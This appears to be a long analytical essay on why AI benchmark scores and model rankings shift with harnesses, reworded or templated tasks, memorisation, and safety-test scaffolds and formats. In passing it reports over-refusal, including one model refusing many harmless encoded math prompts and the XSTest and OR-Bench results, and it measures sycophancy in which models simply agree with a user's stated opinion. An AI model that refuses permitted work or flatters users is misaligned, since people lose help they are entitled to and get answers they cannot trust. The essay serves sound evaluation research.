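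*Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2026) had already rewritten benchmark tasks to resemble developers' real requests. According to Kim and colleagues, those rewrites changed several properties of a request at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused a change in score. If the casual tone lowers scores, model developers should train for it. If missing information lowers them, having the agent ask a question before it starts may help more. Kim and colleagues' own 6.4-point drop has the same ambiguity, which only the four-model experiment resolves.

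Benchmarks built from real coding sessions, such as the private one run by the code-editor company Cursor, have authentic requests. But each request comes with its own project and difficulty, so these benchmarks can't isolate the effect of how a user asks.

### A common setup or a tailored one

A model's conditions of use also include the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people playing for the first time. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, uses to test models.

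The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter lets a model use the features its developer built for long tasks. For OpenAI's models, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Across six settings for the amount of reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter, so the setting mattered much less with the adapter.

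TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives these scores for three leading models.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
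| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's best published score is 19 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2's, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 11 on the harness that both models used. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with OpenAI's tools for managing its memory, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with only its own notes. The table has no adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2, so it is unclear which would win if each used its own developer's tools. The standard scores are a poor guide to the answer, since Gemini 4 Argon gained almost 48 points from its adapter.

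A common setup is useful for comparing models because it removes differences in the surrounding software, but it doesn't affect all models equally. A model that relies heavily on hidden reasoning may lose more when the harness discards that reasoning than a model that writes good notes. A tailored setup is useful for predicting what customers will get if they use the same features. The 100% score is therefore the relevant one for a firm that builds its product on OpenAI's tools. If a firm's software must work with several providers and passes only plain text between steps, the standard scores may be more relevant.

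OpenAI quotes the 99.9% in *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement for the earlier version. That is a fair description of the product, but it isn't comparable with another company's standard score. ARC Prize has said it will publish both kinds of result, clearly labelled.

Tailoring can also go beyond what customers would use. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the benchmark's public games without this scaffold and 95.35% with it. Part of the gain may come from second attempts, because Zeng and colleagues used more reasoning to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

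Their result shows how much a scaffold can add, but buyers would see a similar gain only if the method also suited their own tasks. Coding benchmarks have the same problem. *SWE-rebench* (2025) warns that developers often tune their scaffolds on part of SWE-bench, which can raise scores there without improving performance elsewhere.

Even a perfect score under tailored conditions applies only to the conditions the test includes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what the user wants. This is a reviewer's impression, not a measurement, but ARC-AGI-3 could hardly have revealed such a weakness, because its games have fixed goals and no user. Bare coding requests would test for it better. Kim and colleagues didn't include the leading models of the time, so their results don't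 show how well the strongest agents cope.

### Whose conditions, and for how long?

Critics of matching deployment conditions can reply that there is no single set of conditions to match. Users differ and their habits change, so a score that is realistic for one group may not hold for another group, or for the same group a year later.

All of Kim and colleagues' data comes from developers who used one logging tool and agreed to share their sessions. These developers worked with agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, but the experiment ran its seven models on a much simpler scaffold, so it reproduced the users' requests without their software. It also used only the first request of each session and didn't let the agent ask questions, although a single question might recover the missing desired behaviour.

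Whether real requests contain little detail depends on what counts as a request. Before the final selection, Kim and colleagues had 1,589 opening messages that asked for new code or a fix. They removed 871, mostly because an AI or another tool had produced the text. Of these, 523 were plans written by Claude Code, which can draft a plan before it starts work. Removing these messages was sensible for a study of how people write, but about a third of the agents in the initial sample started from an AI-written plan, which is probably far more detailed than a typical human request. A benchmark that copied what agents receive, instead of what people type, would look quite different.

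The 6.4-point drop probably also overstates the gap between benchmarks and real use. The 381 tasks come from unusually complete problem statements, while about a quarter of the benchmark bug reports never stated the desired behaviour, so it couldn't be removed from them. The realistic set also leaves out the 12% of real requests that contained more information. If models did as well on those as on the original statements, the average drop would be about 5.6 points.

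Supporters of fidelity can partly answer this objection by letting each user choose the conditions. Kim and colleagues published all the versions of their tasks, so a team that always states the desired behaviour can test models on requests that do the same. The team still has to know how its members write requests, and keep checking as their habits change. Kim and colleagues advise developers to state the desired behaviour when they report a bug, and suggest that agents ask for it when it is missing. If people follow this advice, the benchmark requests that omit the desired behaviour will no longer be typical.

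## Is a changed task still the same task?

Kim and colleagues knowingly gave agents a different task when they deleted the desired behaviour from bug reports. Most invariance tests instead assume that the new version is the same task and about as hard. Either assumption can be wrong. If a rewording accidentally changes the question, the one model that reads it carefully can be marked wrong. New numbers can make a sum harder even for a model that never memorised the old ones. If the ranking changes for either reason, the original ranking may still have been sound.

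### Eight ways to reword a theorem

Thomas and Thomas took 103 theorems from the library of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so the original statements were certainly true. GPT-4o reworded each theorem in up to eight ways, and models judged the statements TRUE or FALSE. The main comparison covered nine models and 50 of the theorems. The table gives the average failure rate of four chat models on each family of rewordings.

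| Family | Example or description | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Connective | "if and only if" becomes "exactly when" | 22.2% |
| Definition | "prime" becomes "has exactly two positive divisors" | 8.7% |
| Comparison order | "√x ≥ 0" becomes "0 ≤ √x" | 8.3% |
| Equivalent statement | The same fact in other mathematical language | 7.3% |
| Synonyms | Different everyday words | 5.3% |
| Active and passive | "n divides 0" becomes "0 is divisible by n" | 5.2% |
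| Quantifier | Another way to express "for all" | 4.0% |
| Notation | "n mod n" becomes "n % n" | 4.0% |

Lean can confirm that reordering a comparison or changing notation keeps the meaning. Changing a logical connective is riskier. One theorem states that a number which divides both m and n also divides m + n. GPT-4o turned this into the claim that a number divides a sum "exactly when" it divides each part, which is false because 3 divides 2 + 4 but neither 2 nor 4. The official answer was still TRUE, although a model that answered FALSE was right.

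Two people checked 15 of the connective rewordings and found this kind of error in seven, or 47%. That rate is for the family where the mistake is easiest to make, not for the whole dataset. Thomas and Thomas removed 11 items from the dataset in all. Removing the seven lowered the family's failure rate from 22% to about 11%, so about half of the models' apparent weakness was a fault in the test. The two people agreed only moderately before they discussed the disputed cases, so even careful readers can differ about whether a rewording is faithful.

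### Finding faulty rewordings by agreement among models

Checking every rewording by hand is slow, so Thomas and Thomas use the models' answers to automate part of it. Their audit, which costs less than $10, flags a rewording if at least six of nine models, or three of four in a smaller panel, get the original right and the rewording wrong. Different models tend to make different mistakes, so when most of them fail on the same rewording, the question itself may be flawed.

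When they applied it to MathCheck, a benchmark that pairs school mathematics problems with reworded versions, it flagged 4 of 129 groups. Removing those groups moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of groups in which a model solved both versions.

| Model | All 129 groups | After removing four |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 123 | 123 |
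| GPT-4o | 122 | 119 |
| Claude Haiku | 121 | 121 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 120 | 120 |

Models next to each other in the ranking were originally one group apart, so almost any edit to the benchmark could have reordered them. GPT-4o fell because it had solved three of the four flagged rewordings and the other models had solved none.

The audit would produce the same pattern if the three rewordings were valid but hard. With four models, the audit flags any rewording that only one of them solves, as long as all four solved the original. Removing such an item can only lower the score of the model that solved it. In one flagged group, a wordy new version led three models to give the full distance of a throw, 1,200 feet. GPT-4o gave the official answer of 200 feet, which was the distance beyond a certain range. If the reworded text still asked for that distance, GPT-4o deserved the credit.

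Another flagged rewording changed "0.5 hours" a day to "30 minutes", and all four models answered 2,100 instead of 35. Since 2,100 minutes is 35 hours, the item is a fair test of unit conversion if it asks for hours and faulty otherwise. Removing it didn't change the models' ranking, because every model had failed it.

Thomas and Thomas also ran a controlled test of the audit with ten valid rewordings and a set of deliberately wrong ones. It caught all eight errors that reversed the truth of a statement and flagged none of the valid rewordings. However, with only ten valid rewordings, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about a quarter. The ten were also ordinary restatements, and the risk of a false alarm is greatest for valid rewordings that are difficult.

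The audit also misses errors. When Thomas and Thomas read 40 of the MathCheck groups, they found faults in four that it had not flagged. In one, "four times as old" had become "four times more than", which strictly means five times as old. The models gave the official answer anyway, so the audit did not detect the error. Agreement among models is therefore an easy way to choose items for a person to read, but a poor reason to delete items that no one has read.

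In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) rewrote the stories in mathematics problems, then discarded many of the versions that all three of their reference models solved, because these might be too easy. Removing shared successes makes models look less consistent, while removing shared failures has the opposite effect. With the strictest setting, the average relative drop in accuracy reached about 28%, compared with at most 13.5% on any of their sets under a moderate setting.

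### Why raw consistency misleads

The arithmetic that links accuracy and consistency on other benchmarks applies here too. With six independent wordings, a model that is 90% accurate gets all six right 53% of the time (0.9⁶), and one that is 96% accurate does so 78% of the time. A six-point difference in accuracy becomes a 25-point difference in consistency, even though neither model is especially sensitive to rewording.

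This accounts for most of the differences that Thomas and Thomas first observed. DeepSeek V3 was 96.4% accurate and got every wording right for 82% of the theorems, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was 86% accurate and got every wording right for 50%. If errors were independent across wordings, that 32-point gap would have been about 40 points. The models were about nine points more consistent on average than they would have been with independent errors, because their failures clustered on the same theorems.

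Thomas and Thomas's conditional inconsistency rate removes part of this arithmetic effect:

rate = (theorems right originally but wrong in at least one rewording) / (theorems right originally)

The results include only rewordings that passed the audit. On the 43 theorems that every model originally got right, the rate ranged from 5% (2 theorems) for DeepSeek V3 to 42% (18 theorems) for Claude Haiku 4.5.

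The rate still depends on the number of rewordings. If a model had a 2% chance of failing each rewording of a theorem it knew, it would change its answer on 11% of those theorems with six rewordings and 22% with twelve. Rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used similar numbers and kinds of rewording.

More accurate models tend to change fewer answers, with a correlation of −0.57 across nine models. With so few models, a correlation of that size could be due to chance, but the data don't support a claim that the rate of changed answers is independent of accuracy. Thomas and Thomas called the rate largely orthogonal to accuracy in a workshop abstract, but they write in the current text of their paper that it still tracks capability.

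To see whether the changed answers were just noise, Thomas and Thomas asked each question eight times with some randomness. Claude Haiku 4.5 reliably failed a rewording on 35% of the theorems it knew, and DeepSeek V3 on 4%. The other models mostly fell between 8% and 18%, too close together to rank, so the measure can so far only identify an unusually inconsistent model. The chat models also had only 20 tokens for each answer, too few to work through a statement. With more tokens, some might have changed fewer answers.

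### The choice of rewordings can decide the ranking

A model that is generally consistent may still have trouble with one type of rewording. In exams, the counterpart is differential item functioning. If θ is a person's ability, a question shows it when

P(correct | θ, group 1) ≠ P(correct | θ, group 2)

for some value of θ. In practice, psychometricians often use a person's total score as a stand-in for θ. The same idea can apply to AI if each model takes the place of a group and a family of rewordings takes the place of a question.

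GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had similar overall accuracy on the theorems, at 94.2% and 93.2%, but they failed on different items. GPT-4o failed none of the comparison-order rewordings, while Sonnet failed 16.7%. On definitions, GPT-4o failed 10% and Sonnet 6%. On a benchmark with only these two families of items, Sonnet would rank higher unless comparison-order items made up more than about a fifth of the test.

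Thomas and Thomas call the general result "No-Free-Benchmark". None of their nine models was best on all eight families, so the choice of families and the number of items from each affect which model ranks first. Weighting the tasks in a suite raises the same problem.

The principle is sound, but the example rests on very few items. The reported percentages imply that Sonnet's 16.7% failure rate was two errors in twelve items. On the full set of 103 theorems, the family has 24 items, and Sonnet again made two errors, a failure rate of 8.3%. On the 50 definitions, GPT-4o made five errors and Sonnet made three. Across all pairs of families, tau between the models' rankings ranged from 0.00 to 0.91, but the most extreme reversals involved the two smallest families. Thomas and Thomas advise caution about those. Evaluators should report results by family, but they need many more items per family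 before concluding that two models have opposite weaknesses.

### New numbers in old problems

Templates go further than rewording because they also change the correct answer. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, into templates and generated 50 new versions of each. In one template, a cook peels shrimps and then fries them in batches. If she peels 6 a minute and fries batches of 30 in 10 minutes, 90 shrimps take 90/6 + (90/30) × 10 = 45 minutes. Replacing 6, 30, 10 and 90 with 12, 45, 17 and 180 changes the answer to 180/12 + (180/45) × 17 = 83 minutes. The steps are the same, but the arithmetic is a little harder.

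The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions. The hypothesis in *GSM-Symbolic* was that language models can't perform genuine logical reasoning and instead replicate steps from their training data. That is only one of several possible explanations. The drop in model i's score can be written as

dᵢ = mᵢ + hᵢ + eᵢ

where mᵢ is the advantage the model had on the original questions because it had seen them in training, hᵢ is the effect of any extra difficulty, and eᵢ is chance. If the leading model had memorized more of the original questions than its rival, the order may change, and in that case the new ranking is the better one.

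Chance matters more here than the 5,000 new questions suggest, because scores on them are compared with scores on only 100 original questions. A model that gets 85% of 100 questions right has a standard error of about 3.6 points. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars are too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. The fact that so many models declined together doesn't rule out chance, because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be easier than a typical draw from the templates, every model's score would have dropped.

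Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models, all openly downloadable and with fewer than 30 billion parameters. They estimated

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × new + uₜ

where "new" is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and uₜ is the difficulty of template t. This prevents 50 versions of one problem from counting as 50 independent pieces of evidence. The effect of newness, b, was statistically significant for only eight of the 20 models, even before any correction for running 20 tests. The other twelve may still have had small drops that 100 templates couldn't detect.

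They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers. To measure this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question, which gives about 5.2 for the first shrimp problem and 6.2 for the second. Once they adjusted for this sum, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. They concluded that learned patterns were the best explanation for only two models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, and they couldn't rule out sensitivity to the prompt's format.

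### The same logic can be much harder

Problems made from the same template share the same solution steps but can vary widely in difficulty. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched for the names and numbers that gave a model the most trouble when filled into a template. The search favoured versions for which the model's response differed most from its responses to versions it had solved. The resulting performance drops were up to five times larger than with random draws. The seven models were older open ones, but the finding applies to any benchmark built from templates. A reported drop depends on which versions the researchers drew. A search run separately for each model also gives every model a different test, so the results can't be used to rank them.

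A transformation can also make a task harder without changing its meaning. *GSM-Identity* (Negi, Puccetti and Esuli, 2026) replaced the numbers in school problems with equivalent but less obvious expressions. Singh and colleagues kept the calculation and the answer fixed, but one of their rewritten problems adds a step for the model by giving a shopper's change as 1% of $1,100, where another version gives it as $11.

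New numbers alone had a small effect on the newer models that Singh and colleagues tested. Across 14 model settings, accuracy averaged 2.4 points lower on Mirzadeh and colleagues' versions than on the originals. The drops ranged from 0.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 5.2 for GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning, a spread that could reorder models that start within a few points of each other. When Singh and colleagues also rewrote the stories, the average drop grew to 8.3 points, though their filter had removed many of the easier versions.

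In its best-known experiment, *GSM-Symbolic* added a supposedly irrelevant clause to each problem, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) found a similar drop with newly written clauses, but many of them arguably did affect the answer. In one, three of a player's baskets later turned out to be worth two points instead of three. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 clauses as truly irrelevant, and on those, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most two percentage points.

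This is good evidence that ambiguity caused most of the original drop, but as with the audit of reworded theorems, an AI auditor may discard exactly the clauses that mislead AI models. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the clauses, while Claude Opus 4.6, the second auditor, kept 36%. The drop was statistically indistinguishable from zero under either auditor, so the result is less likely to depend on one model's judgement.

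Models differ more on harder problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 reversible ways, such as spelling every word backwards or alternating the words of two problems. The prompt explained how to undo each change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected, while the accuracy of open models fell by up to 54% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts, which would lower its rank for a reason unrelated to mathematics.

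Golikov and colleagues argue that the difficulty stays constant because a person with pen and paper could easily decode the text. But a model has to decode the text before starting on the problem, and an answer that ran past 32,000 tokens counted as wrong. The benchmark therefore tests decoding and mathematics together. It is useful to someone who expects garbled input, but a change in rank on it doesn't show that the original AIME ranking measured mathematical ability incorrectly.

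### New coding tasks and memorized ones

Memorization is a particular concern for coding benchmarks because the bugs and their fixes are public. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,319 tasks collected from issues posted since January 2024 in 93 software projects. The best combination tested, the OpenHands scaffold with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 19.25% of these tasks, compared with 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified under the same setup.

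Zhang and colleagues suspect that systems have been fitted too closely to the old benchmark. To investigate, they compared the 216 new tasks that came from projects already in SWE-bench with the other 1,103. The system solved 23.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench projects and 18.9% of the others, even though the SWE-bench projects were larger. The 4.1-point difference has a standard error of about 3.1, so it could easily be due to chance. Even if it is real, it is far too small to explain a gap of 24 points.

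Differences in difficulty could explain much more of the gap. Developers screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified by hand, whereas an automatic process built the new set. Success also depended heavily on the size of the fix. The system solved 48% of the tasks that needed fewer than five changed lines in one file, but less than 10% of those that needed changes to three or more files. Nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from memorization unless the two benchmarks are matched on such features. Within the new set, the solve rate was also fairly steady across issues from early 2024 to early 2025, so there is no clear sign that older issues were easier because models had seen them.

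The models' ranking depended on the scaffold. On a subset of 300 new tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first of four models with OpenHands but last with Agentless. With SWE-agent, it tied for the highest score of any model and scaffold combination. Its last place with Agentless means little, because the four models' scores there were within two percentage points (six tasks) of each other.

Other researchers look for memorization directly, without changing the task. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models a task's number and a few fragments of its description, but none of the code. Experts then checked whether the models produced details they could only have remembered. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models named the right file from memory up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% of the time on projects outside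 it. Some of the correct answers may have been good guesses, because the rate was also high outside the benchmark.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. But contamination can raise scores without changing the order much. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the tasks it identified as contaminated and rescored the ten leading systems. Seven of them used models from the Claude 4 family, and each lost 8% to 11% of its score. Two systems that both started at 70% would end up at most about two points apart. On Multi-SWE-bench, which covers more programming languages, systems lost up to 56%, so the order could change more.

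New tasks can also have faults of their own. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Replacing a benchmark to avoid memorization can therefore swap one source of error for another, and the old and new rankings may differ while both are wrong.

### Does invariance show understanding?

Many of these researchers also want to know whether models reason. Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026), in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, hold that true reasoning requires invariance, because problems with the same structure should get the same solution. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) treats this as a matter of degree. The probabilities that a model gives to its possible outputs should differ by no more than some small amount ε between a prompt x and a version Tx with the same logic. On this definition,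 one changed answer doesn't prove that a model can't reason, but frequent changes show that it reasons imperfectly.

Wasi, Khan and colleagues test the claim most directly in *InvariantBench*, which has 1,200 problems in four equivalent forms each. Strong models lost 1–5% of their accuracy when the form changed. But most of the 15 models were fully consistent on fewer than 5% of the problems, compared with more than 48% for the best systems and more than 98% for people. *InvariantBench* concludes that high accuracy greatly overstates reasoning ability.

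Consistency depends partly on accuracy, which weakens that conclusion. A model that answers all four forms of a problem correctly is consistent on that problem, so any inconsistency means at least one wrong answer. A model that is inconsistent on 95% of the problems must therefore get at least 24% of its answers wrong. Most of the models were thus at most 76% accurate across the four forms, and their low consistency partly reflects problems they couldn't solve in the first place. If errors were independent, the best systems' 48% consistency would correspond to about 83% accuracy on each form, and the human figure of 98% to about 99.5%. The comparison shows that people found the problems very easy, but showing that they are also less sensitive to form would require problems that people and models solve equally often.

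Some changed questions may also be harder to process without being harder to understand. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared logically equivalent versions of 350 questions and found that negation caused more inconsistency than ordinary rephrasing. One example is whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals. Many people who know that cats are mammals would hesitate over that question. Thomas and Thomas also checked whether variation between wordings was specifically related to logical ability. Across their nine models, the variation had a correlation of about 0.62 with both a test of general facts and a test of formal logic.

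Consistency can even be a sign of memorization. *Cross-Context Verification* assumes that a model that has memorized a solution will reproduce it in every session, while a model that works it out will produce different solutions. Singh and colleagues found that models sometimes gave the original answer to versions in which the numbers had accidentally changed. A test that scored models on keeping their answers the same would count these responses as successes.

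A better test of understanding also includes small changes that should alter the answer. Thomas and Thomas wrote a false counterpart to each of 50 theorems, for example by dropping a condition, and then reworded both the true and the false statements. Averaged over true and false statements, Claude Sonnet scored 93.2% and Claude Haiku 89.3%, so neither was answering TRUE to everything. Haiku's inconsistency came mostly from rejecting true statements in unfamiliar wording. Of the statements it first judged correctly, it wrongly rejected at least one rewording of about 40% of the true ones, but wrongly accepted a rewording of only 15% of the false ones.

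## Do safety results survive changes of wording, format and judge?

A reworded theorem is still true, so a model that rejects it has made a mistake, and averaging over many wordings shows how often it does this. Safety tests, however, often have no single correct answer. A model can respond well to a dangerous request by refusing, giving only general information or redirecting the user, so a judge, usually another language model, has to decide whether each response was safe.

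An average is also less useful in safety testing. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in four wordings and complies in the fifth. Its 80% refusal rate is a reasonable forecast for a user who asks once, but somebody determined to get the answer can try all five. A missed failure can also be far more serious than a lost place in a ranking, because a company may use a safety score in deciding whether to release a model. That decision depends on the score itself rather than the model's rank, so score invariance matters more here than for a capability leaderboard.

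### Six models in three scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models of February 2026 on four benchmarks, which gave 60,112 scored evaluations. The benchmarks measure different things that come under the heading of safety:

- BBQ has questions about people from different social groups. Often the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the model should say so instead of relying on a stereotype.
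- TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions.
- The sycophancy test asks for opinions after the user has revealed their own, and a model passes an item if it doesn't simply agree.
- XSTest and OR-Bench, which Gringras combined, mix harmful requests with harmless ones that may look harmful. A model should refuse the first kind and answer the second.

The first three are multiple-choice tests, which a program marked by extracting the chosen letter. A judge marked the fourth.

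Each model answered the items without a scaffold and inside three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the first copy may revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits a question into sub-questions, separate calls (workers) answer them, and a final call combines the results.

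Pooled over all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of the answers were safe when the models worked alone, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance that differences of up to two points were too small to matter, so only map-reduce had a meaningful average effect. It lowered the safe share by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

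Even this average combines losses and gains. Map-reduce lowered scores by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA and about eight on BBQ, but raised them by 8.4 on XSTest and OR-Bench, where models refused fewer harmless requests. Some models also refused fewer harmful requests.

Gringras's main results concern scores, but the models' order follows from them. The table gives the percentage of safe answers over all four benchmarks.

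| Model | Alone | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | 72.6 | 69.5 | 66.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | 70.1 | 69.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 55.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 | 69.4 | 70.8 | 67.9 |

The sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, has no valid sycophancy results. On the other three benchmarks it scored between 87% and 90% in every setup.

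Opus 4.6 ranked first of these five models in all four setups. With the critic, the other four finished within two points of one another, so their order means little. With map-reduce, DeepSeek V3.2 went from three points ahead of Llama 4 to 13 points behind it, and Opus 4.6's lead over the next model shrank from about 12 points to about two.

### What map-reduce leaves out

Map-reduce lowers scores partly because the workers don't receive the answer options. In one BBQ item, the options are Robert, Margaret and "Not answerable". A worker given only a sub-question isn't told that it may decline to name anyone. The final call receives the original question and its options, but also the workers' conclusions. Gringras recorded the text passed between calls in a sample of 150 runs and found marked options in half of the original questions but in almost none of the workers' prompts.

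In a follow-up with five models, Gringras put the options back into every worker's prompt. Each model answered 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA.

| Model | Safe answers alone | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

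Together the models lost 173 safe answers under map-reduce and regained 103, or about 60%, when the options were restored. Opus 4.6 recovered almost completely, while Llama 4 didn't recover at all. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, which may account for some of the gain.

A company that sends multiple-choice questions through such a scaffold would get these worse answers. But people rarely give agents lettered options, so there are usually none for the scaffold to lose. The 7.3-point drop is therefore weak evidence about how map-reduce affects the more common open-ended requests.

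### Opposite movements on one test

On the sycophancy test, map-reduce changed the pooled score by only 0.4 points. The table shows how often each model resisted the user's opinion.

| Model | Alone | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
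| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

Opus 4.6's score fell while Llama 4's rose, and the two changes differ by 35.6 points. Opus 4.6 dropped from first place to third. Llama 4 gained a lot but stayed last, less than a point behind DeepSeek V3.2. A developer who knew only the average effect would wrongly expect no change in either model's score.

The difference may come from how the models split the question. When Opus 4.6 wrote sub-questions, it mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinions about half the time, compared with a quarter for Llama 4. Both models resisted the user much less often when they mentioned these things. Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the questions that prompt a model to mention the user's politics may also be ones where it tends to agree with the user anyway.

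### Multiple choice or open answers

Gringras also compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 220 items. Five models answered each version, alone and in a simpler scaffold that showed every worker the whole question. The table combines results from the two setups.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
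| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Removing the multiple-choice options made the models look safer on all three safety tests and less capable on MMLU, but it also changed the marking. A program extracted the letters in the multiple-choice version, while a judge marked the open answers using a separate rubric for each test. If the judge was lenient, some of the apparent gain in safety came from the marking rather than the models' behaviour.

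The questions about AI were meant to help rule out unfair marking, because the same judge marked them and the score barely changed. But there were only ten of these questions, and the interval around the one-point difference runs from −16 to +15. A language model also reread 30 of the open BBQ answers and found no lenient marks. Neither check shows that the judge was fair on the sycophancy test, which had the largest gap. Having people mark the answers to both versions, without knowing which model wrote them, would give better evidence.

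The two versions also produced different sycophancy rankings. GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57% to 42% in multiple choice, but Opus 4.6 led by 75% to 60% in open answers. Gringras presents this as an example of how format can reorder models. But Opus 4.6 led by 49% to 42.5% on the 500 multiple-choice items in the main experiment. The format comparison used only 70 sycophancy items, so the choice of items may explain why GPT-5.2 led in that comparison's multiple-choice version. On BBQ, the open-ended scores ranged only from 97.5% to 100%, too narrow a range to rank the models.

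### How far one safety score generalises

A developer might want to average all these benchmarks and setups into one safety score. To judge whether that score would be reliable, Gringras used the generalizability coefficient, a measure from educational testing. Exam designers want results that would hold with other tasks and markers, so *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats an exam's tasks and markers as samples from larger sets. Gringras assesses models instead of students and treats benchmarks and setups as the samples.

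Adapted from the general form in *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), the coefficient for b benchmarks and s setups is

G = M / (M + B/b + S/s + E/(bs))

M is the variance between the average scores the models would have over every possible benchmark and setup. B measures how much the differences between models change from one benchmark to another, S does the same for setups, and E is the remaining variation. A benchmark that is equally hard for every model adds nothing to these terms, because it doesn't affect the comparison. G is 1 when the models would keep the same relative scores on any benchmarks and setups, and 0 when the observed differences come entirely from the ones chosen.

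For five models, four benchmarks and four setups, G was 0.251, so only about a quarter of the variance in the average scores reflected lasting differences between models. M, the variance from those differences, was about 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. The other terms in the denominator must then add up to about 0.0021, a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The choice of benchmarks and setups would therefore affect a model's relative score more than its underlying safety does. Most of this effect comes from the benchmarks. Gringras estimates that using 12 benchmarks and eight setups would raise G to 0.51.

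The 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879, so five models are too few to tell whether the combined score is useless or very good. The estimate also changes a lot with the data. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy test, and to 0.37 when Gemini 3 Pro is included, which requires a different estimation method. This uncertainty is a good reason not to base a release decision on the combined score, but it doesn't prove that the score is unreliable.

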